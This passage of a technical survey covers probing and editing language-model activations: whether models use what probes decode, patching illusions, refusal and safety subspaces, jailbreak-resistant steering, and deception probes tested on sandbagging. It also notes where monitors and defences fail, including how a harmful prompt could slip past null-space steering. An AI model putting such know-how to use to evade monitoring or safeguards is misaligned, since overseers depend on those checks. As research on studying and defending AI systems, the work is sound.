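| Random features | 0.8% | 0% |

The model does use information that this probe reads, because removing the probe's whole direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers. Judging the probe from its weights would be a mistake, since a feature can align closely with the probe yet be inactive on most statements, and removing it changes nothing on those statements. Once Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing 16 features had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction.

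The gap between shared and probe-only features is also less stable than the headline figures suggest. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The flips did not restore honesty. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results all come from one layer of one model.

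### Used, though a probe finds little

A weak probe can also miss information that the model does use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds an extra token that collects the final answer.

In one experiment, researchers copied an object's activation from an image with two objects over the same object's activation in an image with only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from one to two, although the object itself was the same. The copied activation must have carried information about the rest of the image, yet probes on object patches in those layers recovered the total count poorly. In the final layers, probes on the same patches exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying their activations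 did not change the model's count.

The second half of this result is partly due to the model's design, since the answer is read from the extra token and little or no computation remains that could use the patches. The first half is more surprising, but three ordinary explanations are possible. Copying transfers the whole vector, including anything encoded nonlinearly, while the probe detects only linearly encoded information. The probes also had just 750 training images for vectors of 768 dimensions, which makes a faint signal hard to learn. Finally, the patches may hold only a rough count. When the original image had three objects, copying one object's activation into an image of that object alone raised the count to two, never to three. An overseer who stopped monitoring a layer because probes did badly there could miss computation taking place in it.

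### A right answer inside a wrong one

Some models give a wrong answer even when a probe can find the right one in their activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list such as "KEY1 = apple, KEY2 = banana", separated by filler text, and asked for the value of KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 20% of the time. On trials where it named the wrong candidate, a probe on the last layer picked the correct word out of about 50 in 74% of cases, compared with 2% for guessing.

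Karim and colleagues describe the answer as present but not used. It may be more accurate to say that the answer was used but outscored, since the last layer feeds straight into the unembedding. The information could have raised the correct word's score while a more recent word still scored higher, and a probe trained on such errors could learn to choose the word with the second-highest score. The information also fades, and with 512 tokens of filler the probe recovered only 39%. Repeating the correct pair every 128 tokens raised the model's score at 1,024 tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400, but this supplies the information again, so it can't show that the model had it all along.

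In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a similar gap with questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, a probe recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35–53% of the time.

It is harder to tell whether the models used that information. Deleting the probed subspace in one model removed 96% of the difference between its predictions for paired questions with opposite answers. But Ding and Zhang had built the subspace from the differences between such pairs, so it would also contain any other information that distinguished the paired questions. A method designed to erase all linear information about the answer removed only 22% of the difference in predictions. Much of the larger effect may therefore have come from deleting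 information other than the answer.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a model's activations separated dangerous from safe medical cases almost perfectly, but its answers were more than 50 percentage points worse at distinguishing them.

### What an unused signal is worth to a monitor

A monitor needs to read something that reliably accompanies the state an overseer cares about, whether or not it causes the model's behaviour. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), much safety research uses probes to test whether activations hold information about the truth when a model's own answer is unreliable. The wrong-answer experiments show that activations sometimes do. A monitor that read only what determined the output would probably have repeated many of the model's errors, but this is an inference, since neither study compared such monitors.

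Measurements during training also support reading signals before there is evidence that the model uses them. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found probes with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from training step 1,000 onwards, at every model size tested. Pushing activations along the same directions had no effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. The models may still have used the signals, because a model may need information without responding to a push along one direction. But an overseer who waited for evidence of causal influence would have ignored probes that worked throughout.

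If every probe had to read a signal the model uses, the probes excluded would also differ between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) decoded an organism's category with 90% accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B. Editing activations along the directions they found moved the model towards a chosen category in 65% of cases in Llama but only 12% in Qwen. The method therefore detects the category nearly as well in Qwen as in Llama, even though editing those directions has much less effect there.

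The argument against monitoring a signal the model does not use is that the signal may become inaccurate when conditions change, because training puts no direct pressure on the model to keep it accurate. If the network with two copies of $y$ reads only the first, a monitor on the second could work perfectly when tested but be useless after a month of further training. This argument is based on how training works, and none of these experiments tracked matched probes on used and unused signals through further training.

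The experiments on bracket models come closest to testing whether a model uses what a probe decodes. On longer sequences than the probes had been trained on, the depth probe's correlation with the true depth fell from 0.67 to 0.18, and its estimates became worse than always guessing the average. The models stayed at least 99.4% accurate, and a probe for the type of the last open bracket, which the task does require, stayed at 100%. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model of English grammar. A probe for whether the subject was singular or plural kept working on unfamiliar sentences, while one for the number of distracting phrases failed badly.

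These comparisons are confounded by task difficulty. The probes that survived distinguished between a few categories, while those that failed estimated numbers, often beyond the range of their training data. That is harder whether or not the model uses the number. Even a signal the model uses may not stay stable, because training can change how the model writes it and how it reads it at the same time.

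*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* points out that small probes are easy to retrain when the underlying model changes. If the model does not use the signal a probe reads, knowing when to retrain would be harder. An overseer could not tell from the model's behaviour that the probe had stopped working, and would need fresh examples with known answers to check it. Such examples are difficult to obtain for a property such as deception.

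## Editing a subspace to change behaviour

Unlike a probe, an edit is useful only if a later part of the network responds to it. Getting a response is fairly easy, but it is harder to tell whether the edit worked through the model's own mechanism and to keep it from changing other behaviour.

### Deleting, patching and steering

Most edits to activations take one of three forms. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen subspace, so that $VV^{\top}x$ is the part of the activation vector $x$ inside it. Deletion subtracts this part:

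$$x_{\text{deleted}} = x - VV^{\top}x.$$

Patching replaces it with the corresponding part from another run:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + VV^{\top}(x_{\text{source}} - x).$$

Steering adds a fixed vector $r$, scaled by a strength $\lambda$:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \lambda r.$$

In the three-unit example, let $V$ be the single direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and start from the state (3, 1, 2), so the receiver gets (4, 2). Deleting the component along $V$ gives (1, −1, 2), and the receiver gets (0, 2). Patching from a run in the state (5, 5, 7) gives (6, 4, 2), and the receiver gets (10, 2). Steering by (3, 3, 0) has the same result here, but not on other inputs, because it adds 6 to the receiver's first number, while patching from that run sets that number to 10.

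Deletion, which seems the most neutral of the three edits, can put the model in a state it never enters by itself. For example, if activity along a direction always lies between 8 and 12, deletion sets it to zero, well outside that range.

An experimenter can also make an edit permanent by changing the weights. Replacing a component's output matrix $W$ with $(I - VV^{\top})W$ stops the component from writing to the subspace on any input.

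### How a patch can create a pathway

Suppose a component's activity has two coordinates. The first tracks some feature, but nothing later uses it. The second can affect the output, but it is always zero. The base run is in state (−1, 0) and the source run is in state (1, 0).

An experimenter now patches along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs have projections of $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$ onto $v$. These differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to the base run.

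| What the experimenter patches | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two runs differ only in the first coordinate, but the patch also changes the second coordinate, by half of that difference. This changes the output through a pathway that neither run used. An experimenter who tried only the last patch would wrongly conclude that this direction carries the feature to the output.

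*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. The paper used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the answer as intended. It applied DAS to the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and to the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity have no effect on the rest of the model.

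The table shows how far each patch reduced the gap between the two names' scores. A reduction of 100% closes the gap on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
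| The part of it that three mover heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the two-coordinate case. Removing its unread part eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly favours the right name. After replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

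The stream direction passes both tests. For the second test, "unread" had to mean unread by the three mover heads because, at least at this layer of GPT-2 small, no direction of the stream is in the null space of every later head's query map. Counting dimensions had not settled whether such a direction existed.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but it stopped working when they removed the part of it that the MLP's output matrix ignores. They also showed that such patches are closely related to rank-one weight edits, which replace $W$ with $W + ab^{\top}$. ROME, a well-known method for rewriting facts, uses edits of this kind and can succeed in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores the information.

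### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the "illusion" label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They interpret the 4.2% figure as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. They also warn that the gap measure can show a large effect when no answer changes. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50%.

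The average gap in this experiment was 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing that gap by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. This is a large effect for one component, since several normally contribute to the signal.

Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may simply return the other run's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

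Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test can reject a direction the model really uses. They take a toy network from the original paper, with hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the second part, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the third unit's direction as an illusion even though the model uses it.

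The calculation depends on leaving the read part shorter than unit length, which shrinks the patch. If the read part is scaled to unit length, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. But the misleading direction in the toy network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, would also pass the test, because its read part lies along the same line. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles. Their GPT-2 case is stronger because it also rests on the whole-MLP patch and the random weights.

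The MLP may really contain two signals that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. They expect to find such a direction in almost any MLP between two communicating components, and it would be odd if all those MLPs contained cancelling signals.

The two groups mostly agree about the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in layer 8, patches in the stream switched the answer as intended in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for patches in the MLP. What we call the MLP result matters a great deal to someone who wants to infer how the unedited model works, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour.

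### Edits that leave the natural range

The patched state (0, 1) was unlike either run, and this is common. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured departures from the model's usual activations for three common methods, including DAS.

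An edit can push activations outside their natural range without causing a problem. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if nothing later in the model responds to it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. How much harm it does depends on the claim the edit is meant to support, since an edit may show that a direction can control behaviour without showing that it normally does.

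Telling the two apart is difficult because nobody knows the true mechanism of a real model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by planting pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit has a threshold slightly above the highest value its input reached on the test prompts, so it stays inactive on those prompts unless an edit pushes its input past the threshold. Switching the planted units off then shows which edits depended on them.

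DAS readily found these pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successful edits got most of their effect from planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76% and was lowest in GPT-2. An optimiser uses whichever pathway is easiest, which may not be the model's own mechanism.

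On the pronoun task, measuring how far edited activations lay from natural ones was worse than guessing at identifying edits that worked through a planted pathway, with an AUROC of 0.21–0.46 for two common distance measures. These edits tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

Liu and Chen had more success with later neurons. They limited each one to its range in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

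In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is only partly reassuring, because the same test missed at least 97% of the planted pathways' successes when each neuron stayed in range. In one worrying case, Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the strongest direction and the one it had already found, and 49 of its 154 successes on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B then relied on out-of-range activity.

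Before treating a successful edit as evidence about the model, an experimenter should check whether the model itself writes to the subspace. This means projecting the outputs of earlier components onto it during ordinary runs. In the name task, Makelov and colleagues found that the inhibition heads write to the stream direction. The mover heads read from it, as shown by its cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which their attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

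They also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier components write at that position passes through it. Patching the whole component is an easy additional test. If that has no effect but patching one direction has a large effect, the direction needs further checking. Trained directions should also work on new examples, preferably with different wording.

### Is there a separate subspace for safety?

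Even an edit that uses the model's own mechanism may change more than intended. Safety training alters a model's weights. If that change lies in a separate subspace, projecting later updates away from that subspace could protect safety without making the model less useful.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then trained the safety-trained model further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update inside that subspace.

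If the subspace were specific to safety, it should matter more for the harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues report that its strongest directions made both kinds of update more effective than random directions did. That advantage was not always visible. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, for example, keeping three quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 1.90 out of 5 with the strongest directions and 1.92 with random ones. Neither result indicates that the strongest directions are specific to safety.

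They also trained models on data in which 20% of the examples were harmful, then removed the candidate subspace from the update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematical ability fell faster, so removing random directions would have been a better defence.

Ponkshe and colleagues compared the subspaces that hold most of the activation on mathematics prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable, which is too strong. Suppose activations on harmful prompts have a first coordinate near 1 and those on harmless prompts have one near −1, with the same spread along a second coordinate. Both sets span the same plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, yet a probe on the first coordinate separates them perfectly.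 The evidence counts against a subspace reserved for safety, but a direction that distinguishes harmful prompts could still exist.

### Side effects between kinds of refusal

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured the side effects of deleting a subspace. They used GPT-4 and Gemini to generate requests in five categories that models commonly refuse, including copyright, deception and sexual content. For each category, they took the differences between activations under instructions to comply and under instructions to refuse, and used the top two principal components of those differences as the category's subspace. They then deleted one category's subspace and measured how much the log-probability of "REFUSE" relative to "COMPLY" changed for every category, in nats.

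| Model | Effect on the same category | Average effect on the others | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Deleting one category's subspace changed decisions about other categories almost as much as decisions about its own. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma, deleting the deception subspace strongly affected decisions about sexual content, but deleting the sexual content subspace had little effect on decisions about deception.

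Overlap between two subspaces only roughly predicted these effects. The correlation between overlap and effect size was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and about 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a different pattern. Large effects occurred mainly when the subspaces overlapped and the deleted one was also close to the directions that track the choice between refusing and complying. Sharma and colleagues found broadly similar patterns with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

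Side effects this large are less surprising given that the deleted subspaces still contained the shared refuse-or-comply signal, which Sharma and colleagues had removed only for the overlap calculation. All five categories end in a choice between the same two words, so deleting that signal for one category should affect the rest. The experiment shows that this kind of edit can't switch off refusal for a single topic, but not that refusal is entangled with unrelated abilities such as mathematics.

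### Harmfulness along one direction

Other work suggests that harmfulness has a simple structure. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each kind of harm, from weapons to employment scams. A single direction accounted for 95% of the squared length of the probes' weight vectors in all but one layer.

Part of this agreement may come from the data. The harmful questions came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so any general difference between the datasets would make the probes alike. The probes' average accuracy fell from 90% on held-out examples to 65% on other datasets. New probes still worked well after Shah and colleagues deleted the direction each original probe used, so one direction doesn't contain all the information.

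Deleting the main direction only raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to 91%. Steering had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, from 94% to 50%. Later layers therefore respond to steering along this direction, but the model seems either to depend little on the direction's normal value or to be able to get the same information elsewhere.

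*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one dimension was enough to steer refusals that come from safety training in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen, several distinct directions worked about equally well. None of these subspaces fully covered refusal in other contexts. One direction can therefore be enough to control a behaviour that involves many directions.

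The choice of coordinates may matter too. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that a low-rank safety subspace is easier to find among the features of a sparse autoencoder than in raw activations. The paper's proof assumes a particular model of how activations arise from features.

If safety edits have a simple structure, they might transfer between models. The edit's vector would have to be converted first, because two models use different coordinates. *PRISM* (2026) gives a smaller and a larger model the same harmless inputs, reduces each model's activations to their top principal components, and fits a linear map from one set to the other. The map then converts an intervention direction found in the smaller model. This could save the work of finding the direction again, but any part of it that is rarely active on harmless inputs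 would be lost when the method drops the weaker components. A successful transfer would show that the two models arrange the relevant directions in similar ways, but not that the edit leaves other behaviour unchanged.

### Confining an edit to directions other inputs don't use

An edit would have no side effects if it responded only to directions that other inputs never occupy. These directions also form a null space, but the term here means directions in which a chosen set of activations has no component, whereas earlier it meant directions that a reader ignores.

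*AlphaEdit* (2024) uses this idea to rewrite facts in a model's weights. An MLP's output matrix $W$ turns an activation vector, or key, into an output. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys for knowledge the edit should preserve, and let $P$ project onto the directions perpendicular to all of them, so that $PK_0 = 0$. Multiplying any weight change $\Delta$ by $P$ gives

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

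so the preserved keys produce exactly the same outputs as before. For example, if all the old keys have a third coordinate of zero and the new key is (1, 0, 1), an edit that reads only the third coordinate changes the new output and leaves the old ones alone.

In real models, activations usually vary at least slightly in every direction. *BetaEdit* (2026) points out that the true null space then contains only the zero vector, so the method has to treat the directions with the least variation as if they had none. As a result, each edit slightly changes knowledge it should preserve. In Llama-3-8B, these unintended changes grew as edits accumulated and were often larger than those from MEMIT, an older method without the null-space constraint. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the projection is also approximate because it comes from a finite sample of keys.

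*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) found that performance deteriorated beyond a clear threshold in a test with 10,000 edits. The edited models also produced less fluent text, though the study couldn't determine whether the method or a fault in the published code caused this.

Steering can use the same constraint. Researchers usually make a model refuse by adding a refusal vector $r$, the average activation on prompts the model refused minus the average on prompts it answered. This affects harmless prompts as well. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the added vector depend on the activation $h$:

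$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde{\Delta}P\,h.$$

The matrix $P$ removes the directions in which harmless prompts are active. The researchers then fit $\tilde{\Delta}$ to map what remains of a harmful prompt's activation to $r$. In effect, the directions that harmless prompts don't use are used to detect harmful ones, while the edit still pushes activations along the refusal direction, which later layers read.

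They tested this against seven kinds of jailbreak and on four measures of usefulness, which covered mathematics, general instructions and safe questions that sound dangerous. Each cell gives the average share of attacks stopped, then the average usefulness score.

| Model | No edit | Plain refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0%, 67.1% | 100%, 29.1% | 91.9%, 67.3% |
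| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6%, 77.6% | 100%, 19.7% | 97.3%, 75.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7%, 63.8% | 99.4%, 2.4% | 98.2%, 62.4% |

The plain vector stopped almost all attacks, but Llama then answered only 4% of the safe questions that sound dangerous, down from 92.4%. AlphaSteer kept most of the protection and reduced usefulness by less than two points. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped only 63% of attacks written in cipher. The constraint also did better than CAST, an on–off rule that steers only when an activation resembles known harmful prompts. With CAST, none of the three models solved any of the mathematics problems, apparently because CAST misclassified them as attacks. Sheng and colleagues have not tested AlphaSteer on larger models or on reasoning models.

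These results are compatible with the overlap found by Ponkshe and colleagues, who compared the directions that hold most of the activity. AlphaSteer instead relies on the directions in which harmless prompts produce the least activity. Harmful and harmless prompts can be similar along the first set of directions and still differ along the second.

Relying on weak directions makes the method sensitive to unusual inputs. Suppose harmful prompts have a component of 0.5 along such a direction and ordinary prompts have 0.01. To turn the harmful component into a refusal vector of length 10, the matrix needs a gain of 20. An ordinary prompt then gets a push of only 0.2, but a harmless, unusual prompt with a component of 0.25 gets a push of 5, half the full refusal vector. An attacker could also avoid this push by finding a harmful prompt whose activation stays within the directions that harmless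 prompts use.

The sample of harmless prompts therefore matters a great deal. *PatchBench* (2026) notes that the steering term vanishes only for harmless prompts whose activations lie in the span of the sample. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to models that handle images. The method cut the success rate of attacks to 7.3%, and usefulness improved as the researchers added more harmless activations to the sample.

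## Building probes around what later layers read

An overseer who knows which directions later layers respond to could train a probe on those directions alone. This would exclude activity that has little effect on the model, but it might also exclude information the overseer wants. An experiment on any open model could measure both effects.

### A test with three probes

The experimenter picks a layer, collects the input weights of every later component, and combines them into a gain matrix $M$, which measures how strongly those components together respond along each direction. The top $k$ eigenvectors of $M$ are the columns of $V$, and we call their span the read subspace.

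Doubling an attention head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves its behaviour unchanged, but it changes $M$ if $M$ is computed from the two sets of weights separately. Using the combined matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ avoids this. The experimenter also has to decide how much each kind of reader counts, because attention scores and copied vectors are in different units.

The next step is to train three linear probes on the same labelled examples, say honest and deceptive answers:

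1. A read-subspace probe, whose input is $VV^{\top}x$.
2. A remainder probe, whose input is $x - VV^{\top}x$.
3. A control probe, whose input is the part of $x$ inside a random subspace with $k$ dimensions.

The experimenter compares the probes' accuracy on new examples, their accuracy on different kinds of data (transfer), and their causal effect. To measure causal effect, the experimenter swaps the activations' component along a probe's direction between two inputs and records how much the model's output changes.

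Comparing against a random subspace matters because some information is easy to find almost anywhere. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in each, and the average deceptive answer differs from the average honest one by eight standard deviations of that noise. A random subspace of 256 dimensions keeps about a sixteenth of the difference's squared length, which leaves a quarter of its length, or two standard deviations. A probe there would still have an AUROC of about 0.92, so the same score in the read subspace would not be evidence that its directions are special.

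The remainder probe has an unfair advantage because it can use 3,840 dimensions. A fairer comparison would add a probe on 256 of them, chosen to match the read subspace in total variance.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The read-subspace probe is the most accurate, transfers best and has the largest effect | Later layers use the information, and restricting the probe improves it |
| The read-subspace and remainder probes are equally accurate, but only the read-subspace probe has an effect | The model uses one copy of the information and barely reads another, so transfer should decide between the probes |
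| The remainder probe is the most accurate but has little effect | The information is mostly private, and a restricted probe would lose it |
| The read-subspace probe does no better than the control | The information is spread over many directions, or gain is a poor way to choose among them |
| The remainder probe has a large effect | $k$ is too small, or $M$ understates some readers |
| No probe has an effect | The model doesn't use this information for the task, or it has other copies |

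The remainder could have a large effect, because low-gain directions can determine which of two leading tokens a model outputs. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test for several values of $k$.

Ranking directions by gain alone can also fill the read subspace with directions along which the model is rarely active. Reduced-rank regression avoids this by multiplying each direction's squared gain by the variance along it, and the same weighting would work here. But a signal that appears in one input in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the variance, so the weighting could drop the signal an overseer is looking for. Gain alone therefore seems safer for detecting rare behaviour.

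### The nearest experiments

Nobody appears to have published this test. In the closest work, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) chose subspaces from the activations instead of from later layers' weights. They trained deception probes on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on insider trading and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They reduced the activations to their top 100 principal components and looked for a small subset on which a probe would transfer.

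The table shows AUROC on the two harder test sets. On a third, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen using test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
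| Trained on the test domain, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For the second row, a language model read the examples that activated each component most and least, then rated how well the contrast between them would carry over to other settings, without access to the test domains. For the third row, a search added whichever component most improved the score on labelled examples from the test domain, stopping after about 15 components.

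The choice of subspace clearly matters. Variance was a poor guide to it, since the same number of highest-variance components did far worse on both test sets in the table. The components the role-play probe relied on most didn't help either. It is less clear that there is one subspace for deception in general, because only five components appeared in the searches for more than one test set. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the model, so nobody knows whether later layers read the useful components.

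*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) tests a trained probe on image activations confined to a few directions, but takes those directions from the probe's own weights.

How the experimenter fits a probe can affect its causal effect as much as the subspace does. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression. Along each principal component $i$ of the activations, the fitted weight is

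$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_i$ is the covariance with the target, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along the component, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. Least squares sets $\lambda$ to zero, so a tiny variance can produce a huge weight.

Suppose the target has variance 1. One component has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and a second has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second component, even though it explains only 1% of the target's variance and the first explains 25%. With a ridge penalty of $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

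Emneby and colleagues found this pattern when they probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of famous people. For each probe, they replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with another person's, then measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's. With the least-squares probe, the typical error was 3.7 decades, the same as with no swap. The ridge probe reduced it to 2.7, close to the 2.5 from DAS, which searches directly for an effective direction. Yet the least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, explaining 93% of their variance compared with 75% for ridge.

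That 93% is partly due to overfitting. The fit used 8,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions with no held-out test, so least squares would explain about half the variance of pure noise. The researchers' other case is stronger because it rules out sampling noise. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, they fitted probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. The least-squares probe was again the most accurate, and its directions were almost perpendicular to those found by DAS.

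They recommend choosing the penalty that makes interventions work best. This tends to favour directions with high variance, which need not be the ones with high gain. A penalty could use the gain matrix instead, by minimizing

$$\sum_j (w^{\top}x_j - y_j)^2 + \lambda\, w^{\top}(M + \epsilon I)^{-1}w,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A probe could then rely on a low-gain direction only if that direction improved the fit a great deal. This would be a softer version of the read-subspace probe, with no sharp cutoff at $k$, and it is equally untested.

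### Why later layers might force information into linear form

All three probes in the test are linear, so they can find only information that the model stores linearly. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture makes linear storage necessary. They assume that components add their outputs to the residual stream, that the weights are the same at every position, that attention heads copy information through linear maps, and that the unembedding is linear.

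Suppose a reader with matrix $W$ can recover a feature $f$ in every context $c$. This means that some set of weights $\phi$ satisfies

$$\phi^{\top}W h(c) = g(f(c)),$$

where $h(c)$ is the activation vector and $g$ assigns a number to each value of the feature. Let $w_f = W^{\top}\phi$. If two contexts have the same value of $f$, then $w_f^{\top}h$ must be the same in both, so their activation vectors can differ only at right angles to $w_f$. A probe along $w_f$ will therefore work in every context.

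Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable only if a linear reader can recover it, and they show that a linear probe can find whatever a linear reader can recover. The proof of this is sound, but most of the conclusion is already in the definition. The result does not establish how much of the information a model encodes is communicable in this sense.

To test this, they also trained a small transformer to do modular division, with 97 possible answers, and replaced its unembedding with a nonlinear network. The model was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time, still well above the 1% expected from guessing. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe worked too. So a model with a nonlinear reader can store information in nonlinear form but doesn't have to.

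Ordinary transformers have nonlinear readers as well. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 1 or −1, and suppose the model needs to know whether they are equal. No linear probe on $(a, b)$ does better than chance, because each value of $a$ occurs equally often with either answer, as does each value of $b$. But the outputs of two MLP neurons that compute $\max(0, a+b)$ and $\max(0, -a-b)$ add up to 2 when the values match and 0 when they don't, so a linear probe after that MLP can read the answer perfectly. Attention scores are another exception to the argument, as Saurez and colleagues acknowledge, because they multiply the activations at two positions.

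Some properties that matter for safety have this form. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives the example of a mismatch between request and response, when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Detecting a mismatch requires knowing both whether the request is harmful and whether the model refused. A linear combination of a probe score for harmfulness and one for refusal detected mismatches with an AUROC of 0.906, and adding a product of the scores raised this to 0.976. The improvement was larger for subject-verb agreement, where adding a product raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.955 in the largest model tested.

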